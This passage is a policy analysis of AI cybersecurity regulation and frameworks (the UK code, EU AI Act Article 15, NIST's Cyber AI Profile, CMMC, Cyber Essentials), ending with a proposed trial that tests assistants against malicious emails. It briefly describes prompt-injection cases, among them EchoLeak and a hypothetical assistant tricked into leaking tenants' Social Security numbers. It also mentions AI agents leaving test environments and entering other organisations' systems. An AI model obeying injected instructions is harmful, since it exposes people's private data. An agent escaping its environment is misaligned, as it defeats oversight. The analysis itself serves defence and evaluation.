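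An auditor can judge compliance more clearly against the code, but the Profile has a better list of things to look for. The code doesn't define "assets", so a company might leave out the keys that give its agents access to other systems. A sensible audit would combine the code's requirement with NIST's list, which the law firm Covington quotes in its summary of the Profile.

A "shall" helps much less when the requirement is vague. Provision 2.6 limits an AI system's permissions to those "required for functionality" and calls for a risk assessment. The association's assistant still seems to need every tenant's file, the same problem as under PR.AA-05. An auditor could confirm that someone had written a risk assessment but would have little basis for rejecting its conclusion.

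Provision 2.2 has the opposite problem of requiring too much. Developers and System Operators have to ensure that their AI systems are designed to withstand adversarial attacks. No supplier of a language model could comply with a literal reading of this, since attackers beat all 13 models in the Gray Swan competition. The government concedes in provision 3.4 that a higher level of risk will remain whatever controls an organisation applies. The code gives no figure for how much resistance is enough, so an auditor has to decide. ETSI's companion document on assessing conformity, TS 104 216, would be a good place to set a minimum number of attempts and list attacks to try.

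### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, suppliers also need measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. Article 15 doesn't mention prompt injection, but the general duty to resist such attempts covers an injection that changes a system's output.

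The legal category "high-risk" depends mainly on what a system is for. It includes many AI systems for recruitment, so a tool that ranks job applicants would usually have to comply with Article 15. A general office assistant like Copilot normally wouldn't, even though EchoLeak showed how much it could disclose. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure, but that duty mainly covers the model, not the customer's email.

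Article 15 does not apply yet. The original dates for high-risk systems were 2 August 2026 for most and 2 August 2027 for those built into regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, just six days before the first of those dates, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

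| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | Recruitment, education, biometrics, access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into a regulated product | Safety components of lifts or medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was a lack of standards. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary standards, specifications and guidelines before the requirements took effect. Engineers can't design a system to meet a requirement like "appropriate" cybersecurity without knowing what a regulator will accept.

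EU law deals with this through harmonised standards. The European Commission asks a recognised standards body to write one, checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A supplier that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means regulators assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

EN 304 223 doesn't appear to give this presumption, even though its title includes "European Standard". ETSI developed it from the UK code, and the Commission had asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the AI Act. The Estonian catalogue entry for ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) lists no directive or regulation that the standard supports. A recruitment company could still use EN 304 223 to organise its security work and cite the results in its documentation,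 but it would have to show how that work satisfies Article 15 itself, and a regulator could disagree.

A supplier that breaches the duties on high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for a small firm. Many suppliers will therefore probably prefer a less suitable standard that carries the presumption of conformity to a more suitable one without it.

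### US federal agencies

The CSF is voluntary for American companies, but Executive Order 13800 of May 2017 requires the heads of executive branch agencies to use it, or any successor document, to manage cybersecurity risk. SP 800-53 has a firmer legal basis in the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, which requires agencies to follow NIST's mandatory standards. One of these, FIPS 200, requires agencies to select controls from SP 800-53 according to how much harm a failure would do. National security systems, such as those for intelligence and military command, have separate rules that also draw on SP 800-53.

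Agencies have to use the CSF, but that doesn't automatically make the Cyber AI Profile or the control overlays mandatory. An agency can write its own Target Profile, and NIST presents the Cyber AI Profile as voluntary guidance. But an agency's AI assistant is an information system, so the agency already has to choose controls for it. Once an overlay is finished, it would be harder for the agency to justify not applying least privilege to AI by saying that nobody knew how.

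The Profile could also affect agencies through annual evaluations. Inspectors general evaluate agencies' security programmes every year, using questions arranged by the CSF's Functions. If the government added one question about inventories of AI systems, every agency would have to prepare an answer, even without a new law making the Profile binding.

### Section 1513 and defence contractors

Congress has gone further for companies that supply AI to the military. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, became law on 18 December 2025. It requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems the Department buys, and then change the Department's procurement rules so that contractors must follow it. The duty applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system under an agreement with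 the Department.

The framework has to cover insider threats, staff training, supply chains, data poisoning, tampering, theft, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Under the law, it protects source code, model weights, training data and the software used to evaluate the model, as well as the finished model. The most capable systems take priority, and the strictest requirements for them have to provide protection similar to that of national security systems.

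Congress required the Department to use existing documents as far as possible, including NIST's SP 800 series, and to weigh the benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a companion provision, section 1512, which requires a security policy for the AI the Department itself uses.

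The law sets no deadline for the framework. It required only a status update within 180 days, or by 16 June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). *Binders won't stop bullets*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, says that date has passed. By early December there was no public sign of a framework or a draft procurement rule.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the programme that Congress wanted the framework to build on, helps explain the delay. CMMC checks whether defence contractors protect sensitive government information. Its safeguards are 110 requirements in SP 800-171, a NIST publication related to SP 800-53. In the first phase, contractors could assess themselves. The second phase, due on 10 November 2026, would have required about 80,000 companies to pass an assessment by an outside firm.

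On 13 July the Department suspended that second phase. Poireault (2026) reports in *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* that the Department blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and said the programme was driving innovative companies out of defence work. Self-assessments continue, as do some government assessments.

A task force then asked for comments and received more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that more than half supported the pause and some reform. Assessment firms asked how the government would now know whether contractors were following its policies. In October the task force outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

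The dispute has also reached the courts. *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements* (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Florida assessment firm accuses the Department of bypassing public rulemaking. The lawsuit shows one reason binding rules become hard to change. Companies invest in complying with them, or in checking that others comply, and lose money if the rules change.

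Section 1513 therefore directs the Department to extend a programme that it is still redesigning. Progress would probably have been slow even without the pause. Crowell & Moring note that CMMC began with a provision in the defence act for 2020 and took effect only in late 2025. If the AI framework took as long, it would arrive around 2031.

### Ohio's safe harbour

Some US states encourage companies to adopt a security framework without requiring it, through laws known as safe harbours. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, for example, gives companies that adopt one a defence if they are sued after a data breach. The defence applies to tort claims, such as negligence, in which someone argues that the company caused the breach by failing to take reasonable precautions.

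The company has to prove three things:

1. It had a written cybersecurity programme with administrative, technical and physical safeguards.
2. The programme reasonably conformed to a framework on the state's list, which includes the CSF, SP 800-53, SP 800-171 and the ISO 27000 family of international standards.
3. It followed the programme in practice.

The law takes account of the company's size and resources, the sensitivity of its data, and the cost of security tools. After a listed framework changes, the company has a year to comply with the new version. The defence doesn't cover breach of contract or stop regulators from taking action.

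Suppose the housing association were in Ohio and its files included tenants' Social Security numbers. A stranger uses an email to trick the AI assistant into disclosing 40 of these numbers, and one of the tenants sues for negligence. The association argues that it followed the CSF and produces its Current and Target Profiles as evidence.

Those documents could help either side. They show that the association knew its framework and had a plan. They also record that the assistant was missing from the inventory, and that 120 accounts, including the assistant's, could open every tenant's file. The association could reasonably argue that it was following its programme if the leak came a week after the manager wrote the plan, but if a year had passed and nothing had changed, the tenant's lawyer would have written proof that the association knew about the problem and didn't fix it.

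This could discourage managers from writing honest profiles, just as fear of lawsuits discourages candid incident reports. But under Ohio's third condition, a dishonest profile would be of limited benefit. If it recorded least privilege as fully achieved, it would be easy to disprove with the access records, and the association would then struggle to show that it had followed its own programme.

It's unclear whether the association would also have to follow the Cyber AI Profile. Ohio's list includes the CSF, on which the Profile is based. The tenant could argue that a programme for an organisation with an AI assistant can't reasonably conform to the CSF if it ignores NIST's advice on AI. The association could reply that the advice is voluntary and still a preliminary draft, though this reply would be weaker after NIST publishes a final version.

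Utah has a defence similar to Ohio's, while Connecticut protects companies only from punitive damages, the extra sums that courts award to punish a defendant. Since 2025, Texas has also offered protection from punitive damages to businesses with fewer than 250 employees, with requirements that vary by size. Those with fewer than 20 employees need only simple measures such as password policies and staff training.

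### Could the Profile become a legal benchmark?

Lawyers expect the Profile to have legal effects beyond these laws. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026) predicts that it may become a "de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies, and plaintiffs". Neither Crowell & Moring nor the other law firms that summarized the Profile cite a court case, contract or insurance policy in which this has happened. This is at most weak evidence against the prediction, because the firms all wrote soon after NIST released the draft, and data breach lawsuits often take years.

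The prediction is plausible for lawsuits because US courts commonly accept published standards as evidence of what a careful company would do, though not as conclusive proof. Both sides could then cite the priorities in ways NIST may not have intended. A plaintiff could point out that NIST gave access permissions priority 1 and the company left them for later. A company with no plan for AI incidents could reply that NIST gave such plans only priority 3 under Secure. This strengthens the case for dropping the priorities, because a subjective ranking could influence who pays damages.

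For federal agencies, the Profile is most likely to become a requirement through section 1513. Crowell & Moring thinks the Pentagon will probably consider the Profile when it writes its framework, because it has often required contractors to follow NIST standards. The law allows this, since it names the SP 800 series only as one example of the documents to use. However, the control overlays may have more influence than the Profile, because contracts need specific safeguards more than broad outcomes.

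Contracts could make the Profile binding sooner than courts or regulators, because a customer and a supplier need nobody else's permission. Farmer and Abutouq, of the law firm Wilson Elser, list AI-specific contract terms among the Profile's recommendations. But a promise to "follow the Cyber AI Profile" would give a customer little protection, because NIST sets no thresholds and lets each organisation choose its own priorities. The housing association would do better with a clause that limits the assistant to one tenant's file per email and requires the supplier to test that limit and share the results.

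Insurers can also refuse to cover AI at all, instead of asking customers to follow a framework. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance from January 2026. An insurer that excludes these losses has no reason to ask whether a customer follows the Profile. If insurers do start to use the Profile, a likely place is the questionnaire for specialist cyber insurance, where they already ask about safeguards such as backups.

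### When to make guidance compulsory

The main argument for making guidance compulsory is that voluntary adoption leaves out the organisations that most need to improve. A careless supplier can ignore the UK code and sell more cheaply than one that pays for testing. A legal requirement reduces that advantage. It also lets customers compare suppliers on a common basis, because all suppliers have to meet the same provisions instead of choosing their own targets.

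But CMMC shows that a contractual requirement doesn't ensure compliance. Many contractors already had a contractual duty to meet SP 800-171 before the Department created CMMC to check whether they did. Poireault cites a 2025 survey by CyberSheath in which only 1% of defence contractors felt fully prepared for the outside assessments. CyberSheath sells compliance services, so it has an interest in a low figure, and a company can have good security and still feel unready for an audit. Even so, the result suggests that years of self-reporting hadn't given contractors much confidence.

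Outside checks solve part of that problem but are expensive at this scale. A CMMC certificate from an outside assessor lasts three years, so certifying 80,000 companies would take about 27,000 assessments a year, or more than 100 every working day. Much of the cost is the same for a firm with 20 staff as for one with 200, so the smaller firm pays more per employee. The Department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said CMMC was hitting small and medium-sized businesses "inappropriately hard".

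Universities have similar complaints. The higher education association EDUCAUSE asked for more flexible requirements and more access to the Department's compliance experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*). But the former Pentagon official Arrington (2026) argues in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard. The rise in AI-assisted attacks this autumn supports her concern about timing, though it doesn't show that outside audits are the best response.

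Binding rules also go out of date. NIST published a third revision of SP 800-171 in May 2024, but the Department still enforces the second. This gives contractors a stable target, which helps a company halfway through an expensive project. For AI, delay does more harm. NIST added an index of attacks on agents to its attack taxonomy only in November 2026, and a rule tied to the 2025 edition would not include it.

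Certificates have a similar weakness. Harper reports Davies' view that "Compliance doesn't equal security" because an assessment describes one moment while threats keep changing. An AI supplier might also replace the model several times during a certificate's three-year term. An AI certificate would need to expire when the model changed, or at least require the supplier to repeat the security tests. The UK code recommends, but does not require, new tests after major updates (11.2).

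A more familiar problem is that companies spend money on paperwork, because the easiest requirements to audit are often the ones that ask for a document. Requiring a policy on access permissions would not have stopped EchoLeak, but requiring a test of whether an outsider's email could make the assistant send out private data might have caught it, if the testers had been as inventive as Aim Labs.

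These costs are a reason to make only a few things compulsory, and to choose things that people can check. Several provisions of the UK code would qualify. Anyone can confirm in a few minutes whether a supplier has published a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. An auditor can compare an inventory with network records, and a customer knows whether the supplier announced a security update. But if the law required companies to withstand adversarial attacks, they wouldn't know how much resistance was enough until courts or standards bodies decided.

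Who has to comply also matters. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak once for all its customers, who could have done little about it. Requiring the developer to test for such leaks would therefore protect thousands of organisations with one testing programme. If every customer had the same duty, thousands of small firms would have to pay to test a product they can't change. Customers would still have work to do, because only the housing association can decide which of its files the assistant may open.

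## Whether adopting a framework reduces harm

A legal duty to follow security guidance is worthwhile only if the organisations that follow it suffer less harm, and hardly anyone has measured whether they do. The CSF has been in use since 2014, but US agencies have struggled to establish who uses it, let alone whether those users have fewer incidents. The best evidence concerns short lists of specific safeguards, which probably prevent attacks. For AI, researchers have mostly compared the text of frameworks with lists of risks.

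### The case for and the case against

Supporters argue that organisations often fail because their people don't coordinate. The people who understand the AI system, run security and control the budget may never discuss the same problem. A profile gives them a common list. If the housing association's IT manager asks the board for money to limit the assistant's access, they can cite PR.AA-05 as evidence that the risk is widely recognised. The list also saves work for small organisations, which can't study every attack on AI and decide which ones matter most.

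Buyers may benefit too. They can't inspect a supplier's model, but they can ask which outcomes the supplier achieves and how it has tested them. Cyber Essentials, the British certification scheme, provides some evidence for this. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) surveyed 606 organisations that held a certificate or had let one lapse. Of these, 61% said they were more likely to choose a certified supplier, and 48% said a certificate saved them time when checking a supplier.

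Critics reply that broad guidance rarely helps anyone decide what to do next. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) argues that NIST's AI RMF and the NCSC's principles for machine learning give assessors no way to turn evidence about a system into a repeatable result, so two assessors could reach different verdicts from the same logs.

Frameworks can also lead organisations to focus on paperwork. Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance Cautions*, worked with one organisation where 10% of staff did nothing but compliance. Legal incentives may add to this. *NIST's Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) describes renewed hopes that following NIST standards could become a simple way to show reasonable care. Companies would then have a reason to adopt a standard even if it did little for their security.

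The documents also overlap. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) identifies at least four relevant standards for frontier AI. The AI RMF and the international standard ISO 42001 are broad foundations, and the other two largely exist to put them into practice. A company may have to read several documents to find one instruction. Finally, critics say the guidance arrives too late because AI changes faster than committees can write it.

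Whether adopting a framework reduces harm is disputed, and the answer depends on what the organisation would have done without it. Even a vague list could prevent a leak if the housing association's manager would otherwise have ignored the assistant. But if the manager would have spent the same week limiting the assistant's access to tenants' files, the list has delayed more important work. Asking users whether they like a framework doesn't show what they would have done without it.

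### What US agencies could find out

In a series of reviews, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has looked for evidence that the CSF works. For *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020), auditors interviewed 12 organisations, all of which used the framework at least partly. They reported varying benefits, such as identifying risks better. Because 12 selected users can't represent a whole economy, GAO also wanted figures from the nine federal agencies responsible for the country's 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

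Most agencies had none. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) reports that agencies had determined how widely organisations used the CSF in only three sectors, and had identified improvements in two. Later updates to the 2020 review added more. These are the main results from both:

| Where | Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Share of CSF activities that 146 utilities said they carried out | Rose from 38% to 50% after two follow-up assessments | The utilities had volunteered for help, and reported their own progress |
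| Defence industry | Practices assessed more than once in the same organisation | Average improvement of 42% | Organisations that return for another assessment may be the keenest |
| Hospitals | Share of the CSF that hospitals said they had adopted | 70.7% | A single self-assessment, with no earlier figure |
| Energy | Opinions of 57 organisations | 12 reported better basic practices | No independent check |
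| Several sectors | Flaws on their networks that attackers already exploit | The average fell between April 2022 and June 2023 | The organisations also received regular scans, which help them find flaws |

Only the last row measures the state of the networks directly, and no row counts incidents or losses. The Environmental Protection Agency described the water result as an increase of about 32%, which is the 12-point rise divided by the original 38%. The utilities may well be safer, but nobody compared them with similar utilities that had received the same outside assessments and plan of action without the CSF.

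Better figures are hard to get because use of the CSF is voluntary. The Department of Agriculture asked food companies several times. By January 2025 it had concluded that the improvement from the CSF in their sector was unknown, partly because companies were unwilling to share information. The Treasury told GAO that it had no power to make banks answer.

NIST's ransomware profile, published in February 2022, is the closest precedent for the Cyber AI Profile because it applies the same method to a particular threat. Nearly two years later, GAO's *Ransomware Impacts on Critical Infrastructure* found that none of the agencies responsible for four heavily attacked sectors had determined how many organisations followed the profile. Six of the eight industry bodies GAO consulted either didn't know of it or didn't list it among the practices their sector had adopted, and low adoption would limit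 how much the profile could reduce harm.

GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024) recommends that the agencies measure the use of such practices and the effect of federal support. Nine of its 11 recommendations were still listed as open in updates through July 2026. The Department of Transportation objected that a survey would give only a snapshot, based on voluntary answers it couldn't verify. Most of the evidence in the table has the same limits. GAO replied, correctly, that even a snapshot would provide the baseline needed to measure improvement.

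After more than a decade, the argument for the CSF rests mostly on its users' opinions and on reports of what they do, though the lack of figures doesn't show that the CSF has failed.

### Fewer claims among certified firms

Cyber Essentials offers better evidence because it is much narrower. Its five groups of technical controls are firewalls, secure settings, access control, protection against malicious software, and security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire that an assessor reviews. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent tester also checks a sample of the organisation's systems.

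Pye Tait Consulting cites an NCSC figure, based on claims from 2022, that organisations with Cyber Essentials certification made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. Anne W later wrote in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* that certified organisations are 92% less likely to claim, citing the provider of the free insurance that comes with a certificate.

These figures come much closer to measuring harm than a survey of practices does. But firms choose whether to get certified, and careful firms are probably more likely to do so. That alone can create a large difference between certified and uncertified firms, even if certification has no effect.

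Suppose there are 1,000 insured firms, half careful and half careless. Each year, a careful firm has a 2% chance of making a claim and a careless one has a 10% chance, and certification changes neither figure. 80% of the careful firms get certified, compared with 10% of the careless ones.

| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Careful firms | 400 | 100 |
| Careless firms | 50 | 450 |
| Expected claims | 8 + 5 = 13 | 2 + 45 = 47 |
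| Claim rate | 2.9% | 8.5% |

The certified firms are 66% less likely to make an insurance claim, although the certificate has prevented no incidents. The insurer could report that figure accurately, and a minister could quote it as proof that the scheme works.

However, selection could produce a difference of at most 80% in this example, because careless firms are only five times as likely to claim as careful ones. For selection to explain the whole 92% figure, the firms that don't certify would need some hidden disadvantage that made them at least 12.5 times as likely to claim. Carelessness alone probably doesn't do that, so the controls likely prevent some attacks.

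Other differences could still account for much of the gap. A firm with 5 computers has fewer ways to suffer an attack than one with 500. Some certified firms may forget they have free insurance and never claim on it. The published figures don't include the number of firms, their sizes or the total losses, so an outsider can't adjust for these differences.

Selection can also work in the opposite direction, because some organisations improve their security only after an attack. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) interviews the same medium and large businesses and charities over several years. Organisations that had suffered an incident with a real impact were more likely to have improved their use of all five Cyber Essentials controls by the next interview. A simple comparison of adopters and non-adopters could therefore make the controls look harmful, because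 the adopters have had more incidents.

A before-and-after comparison has the opposite fault. In the same survey, 34% of the organisations that had a damaging incident at one interview reported only an incident without damage at the next. Better defences and luck may each explain some of this. An organisation that adopts a framework after an unusually bad year will probably have a better year next, whatever the framework contains.

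Laboratory evidence avoids the selection problem. In a 2015 study by Such and colleagues, which Pye Tait Consulting also cites, the five groups of controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet, and none were mitigated without the controls. This is good evidence that the controls work when installed properly, but weaker evidence for a certificate that relies mainly on a firm's own answers.

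The insurance broker Marsh McLennan has also compared individual safeguards. *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023) matched its customers' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims. Customers that had hardened their systems, for example by closing insecure default settings, were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. Those that used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, were only about 1.4 times less likely to have one. Selection affects these results too, since a company that hardens its servers probably does other things well. But a ranking like this could help NIST decide which controls to emphasise, and it would be easier to check than expert judgement.

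This evidence supports a short list of basic controls more than it supports a framework of 106 outcomes. It is relevant to the Thwart Focus Area because the NCSC believes that good practice stops most AI-assisted attacks. It is much less relevant to prompt injection, which none of the five groups of controls was designed to stop.

Even an effective scheme helps only the organisations that use it. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that about 31,000 British organisations held a certificate in February 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible. In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, 35% of users said they first got one mainly because a government contract required it, which was the most common reason.

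### Problems that remain under full compliance

Stevens and colleagues assumed that an organisation followed a standard perfectly and looked for ways it could still be insecure. They did this for three US standards, which cover federal tax information, payment cards, and the electric grid.

Six researchers read the tax standard line by line and logged every passage that could lead to a security problem. They discarded any issue they didn't all agree on. Smaller teams then read the other two standards. In total, the researchers found 148 issues, 81 of them in the tax standard, and rated each by likelihood and severity.

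Four compliance experts then checked 49 of the issues against their own experience. They confirmed 36, judged 10 plausible elsewhere and rejected 3. The researchers had deliberately included most of the serious issues in the sample, so the 73% confirmation rate can't be applied to all 148 issues.

Several of the problems in the tax standard would matter for AI:

- It required an inventory of devices but no comparison with what was actually on the network, so a rogue machine could end up on the list as a legitimate one.
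- It limited people's access to data according to need, but didn't apply the same limit to machines. The housing association's assistant could have passed.
- It didn't require technicians to check backups before restoring them, so they could reinstall an attacker's software. CSF outcome RC.RP-03 now covers this check.

The standard also made some organisations less secure by requiring staff to change their passwords regularly, which encourages people to write them down. Organisations had to comply even if they knew the rule weakened their security.

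All four experts had seen auditors go through compliance documents line by line, even if, as supporters of frameworks can argue, NIST never meant its guidance to serve as a checklist. Audits also take staff away from other work. At New York City's cyber security agency, preparing for one inspection occupied the compliance team and several technicians for about four months.

New York's experience also shows the value of doing more than a standard requires. Its staff had added a board to review system changes and an automatic alert for new devices, neither of which the tax standard required. These safeguards reduced or removed several of the problems that the researchers had found. An organisation that did only what the standard required would have passed the same audit with those problems still in place.

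In September 2013, for example, auditors certified that the retailer Target met the payment card standard, and that November it suffered a huge data breach. One breach doesn't show that the standard was useless, because nobody knows how many breaches it prevented elsewhere. With their 148 issues, Stevens and colleagues show that full compliance isn't enough for security, but they didn't compare compliant organisations with others, so their study doesn't show whether compliance helps.

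### How AI studies decide that a risk is covered

In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan and colleagues (2025) similarly audited NIST's AI RMF, a British toolkit on AI and data protection, and an EU self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. They identified 136 concerns and calculated that the AI RMF left about 69% of the identified risks unaddressed.

The 69% figure measures gaps in the framework's text, not the share of attacks that succeed against organisations that use the AI RMF. It depends on how the researchers divided up the risks and how much detail they expected before they counted one as addressed. A broad framework will score badly if the researchers look for specific instructions. NIST also left much of the security detail to other documents, so a fairer test would include the CSF and the control catalogue.

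*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* compares approaches on eight features that its authors consider important for assessing AI security, such as whether clear rules connect the evidence to a result. One of these approaches is their own, and they chose criteria that it was built to meet. Their criticism of NIST may still be correct, but a repeatable score would be useful only if systems with better scores suffered fewer successful attacks.

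A GAO comparison shows how much the definition of coverage can matter. GAO checked seven other sets of security practices against the 69 practices in NIST's ransomware profile. Officials at the Transportation Security Administration said their rules matched 71% of those practices. GAO recorded 0% for the same rules because the officials hadn't demonstrated the match.

The same problem arises with EchoLeak, the attack in which a stranger's email made Microsoft's assistant leak private data. Whether the Cyber AI Profile covers it depends on the test:

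| A risk counts as covered if... | Does the Profile cover EchoLeak? |
|---|---|
| the text mentions a relevant safeguard | Yes. DE.CM-09 suggests monitoring an AI system's inputs and outputs |
| the text explains what to do | Partly. GV.SC-01 treats outside text as part of the supply chain, but doesn't say how to restrict it |
| a system with the safeguard resists the attack | Not reliably. Microsoft already checked inputs and outputs, and the attack got past both |

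Only the last test measures protection, and it requires someone to carry out an attack. Studies that stop at the first test will tend to make frameworks look better than they are.

Adoption figures have a similar weakness, because adopting a voluntary framework can mean anything from redesigning a product to citing the framework in a policy. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes the AI RMF as widely adopted, which could mean any of these. In the UK government's survey, 30% of medium and large businesses said in 2025 that they adhered to Cyber Essentials, up from 23% a year earlier. These figures can't be compared directly with the number of certificates, since most eligible organisations are smaller. Claiming to adhere to a scheme is also easier than obtaining a certificate. The Cyber AI Profile has no certificate, so a survey about it would depend entirely on such claims.

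### Are frameworks too slow for AI?

The dates support much of the complaint about pace:

| Document | Progress | Changes in AI around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 | 18 months of drafting, released January 2023 | OpenAI released ChatGPT two months earlier |
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | Released July 2024 | Came 20 months after ChatGPT |
| Cyber AI Profile | Concept paper in February 2025; still a preliminary draft in December 2026 | Attackers ran most of a spying campaign with AI; new models became much better at exploiting flaws |
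| Control overlays | Concept paper in August 2025; no draft volume by early December 2026 | AI agents left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems |
| Guidance on agent incidents | Released October 2026 | Came within months of the first disclosures |

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes an advantage of the AI RMF's long drafting period, which NIST used to gather comments from government, industry and civil society. Those comments probably made the document more credible, but they couldn't prepare it for a product that reached the public just as NIST was finishing.

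Revisions can also be slow. NIST released CSF 2.0 in February 2024 but took more than two years to update its ransomware profile from version 1.1. It approved the updated profile on 30 April 2026, according to the publication history in *Ransomware Risk Management* (Souppaya, Barker and colleagues, 2026). If the Cyber AI Profile takes as long to update after each change, it will usually be out of date.

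The usual reply is that outcomes go out of date more slowly than controls. The outcome that people and programs have only the access they need (PR.AA-05) applied to payroll clerks in 2014 and applies to AI agents now. The rule on changing passwords went out of date because it required a particular method. An organisation that had aimed only to keep strangers out of its accounts could have dropped that method when the evidence changed.

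The guidance on agent incidents partly supports this reply. Building on the CSF's outcomes probably helped NIST and its partner agencies write the guidance quickly, but the guidance also advises stating the limits of an agent's task, which has no CSF code. New technology can therefore make a list of outcomes incomplete even if everything on it remains true.

Guidance that lasts also tends to be less specific. PR.PS-02, on maintaining software, stayed correct when the NCSC began to advise patching within hours, but only because it sets no time limit. The details that make guidance practical are mostly the ones that go out of date, so supporters can't fully defend a framework as both practical and slow to age.

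The complaint about pace therefore applies more strongly to the overlays, which are supposed to supply those details and don't yet exist, than to the Profile's outcomes. NIST could reduce the problem by updating tests and time limits more often than the list of outcomes.

### A study that could settle the question

Nobody can yet know whether the Cyber AI Profile reduces harm, since NIST released the first draft only a year ago. Researchers could find out within a year or two by running a randomised trial.

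Researchers would recruit organisations that use an AI assistant with access to private records and randomly assign them to two groups. Each organisation would get ten days of help from a security consultant. In one group, the consultant and the manager would work through the Profile. In the other, they would work on whatever the manager thought most urgent. Random assignment deals with selection, because careful organisations would be equally likely to end up in either group. Both groups need the same amount of help because otherwise the trial would show only that ten days of expert attention is better than none, which is the main problem with the American water figures.

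The number of reported incidents would be a poor main outcome measure. The Profile encourages better logging and monitoring, so organisations that follow it may detect more incidents and look less secure. Cyber Essentials users already rate their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organisations that have never held a certificate, according to Pye Tait Consulting.

A better outcome to measure would be whether an attack works. Testers could place a fictitious tenant's record in each organisation's system, send the assistant several hundred emails containing malicious instructions, and check whether the record leaked. They wouldn't know which group each organisation was in. They would also need to adapt their attacks to each system's defences, because defences often fail against attackers who adapt.

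Real losses should be a second outcome, but they are too rare for a small trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

$$n=\frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

organisations. The table assumes that following the Profile cuts each rate as shown. The last column allows for half of the Profile group not following through, which halves the difference between the groups.

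| Outcome | Rate without the Profile | Rate with it | Organisations per group | If only half follow through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful AI incident within a year | 5% | 2.5% | 900 | 4,200 |
| The fictitious record leaks in a test | 60% | 40% | 95 | 385 |

The rates are guesses, but the difference in trial size would remain under most reasonable assumptions. A trial based on test attacks would need fewer than 800 organisations even with poor follow-through, while one based on real incidents might need more than 8,000 and would probably have to rely on insurers' records.

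The trial would not measure all of the Profile's possible benefit. If NIST's advice leads a large supplier to fix its assistant, customers in both groups become safer and the trial shows no difference between them. To measure this effect, researchers would have to attack suppliers' products before and after the suppliers adopted the Profile, and compare the change with the change over the same period in products from suppliers that hadn't adopted it.

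The British government is well placed to run the main trial. It already pays for a yearly survey of the same organisations, and the 2025 round reached 794 of them. Researchers could start with these organisations but would have to recruit more, because not all will have an AI assistant with access to private records.
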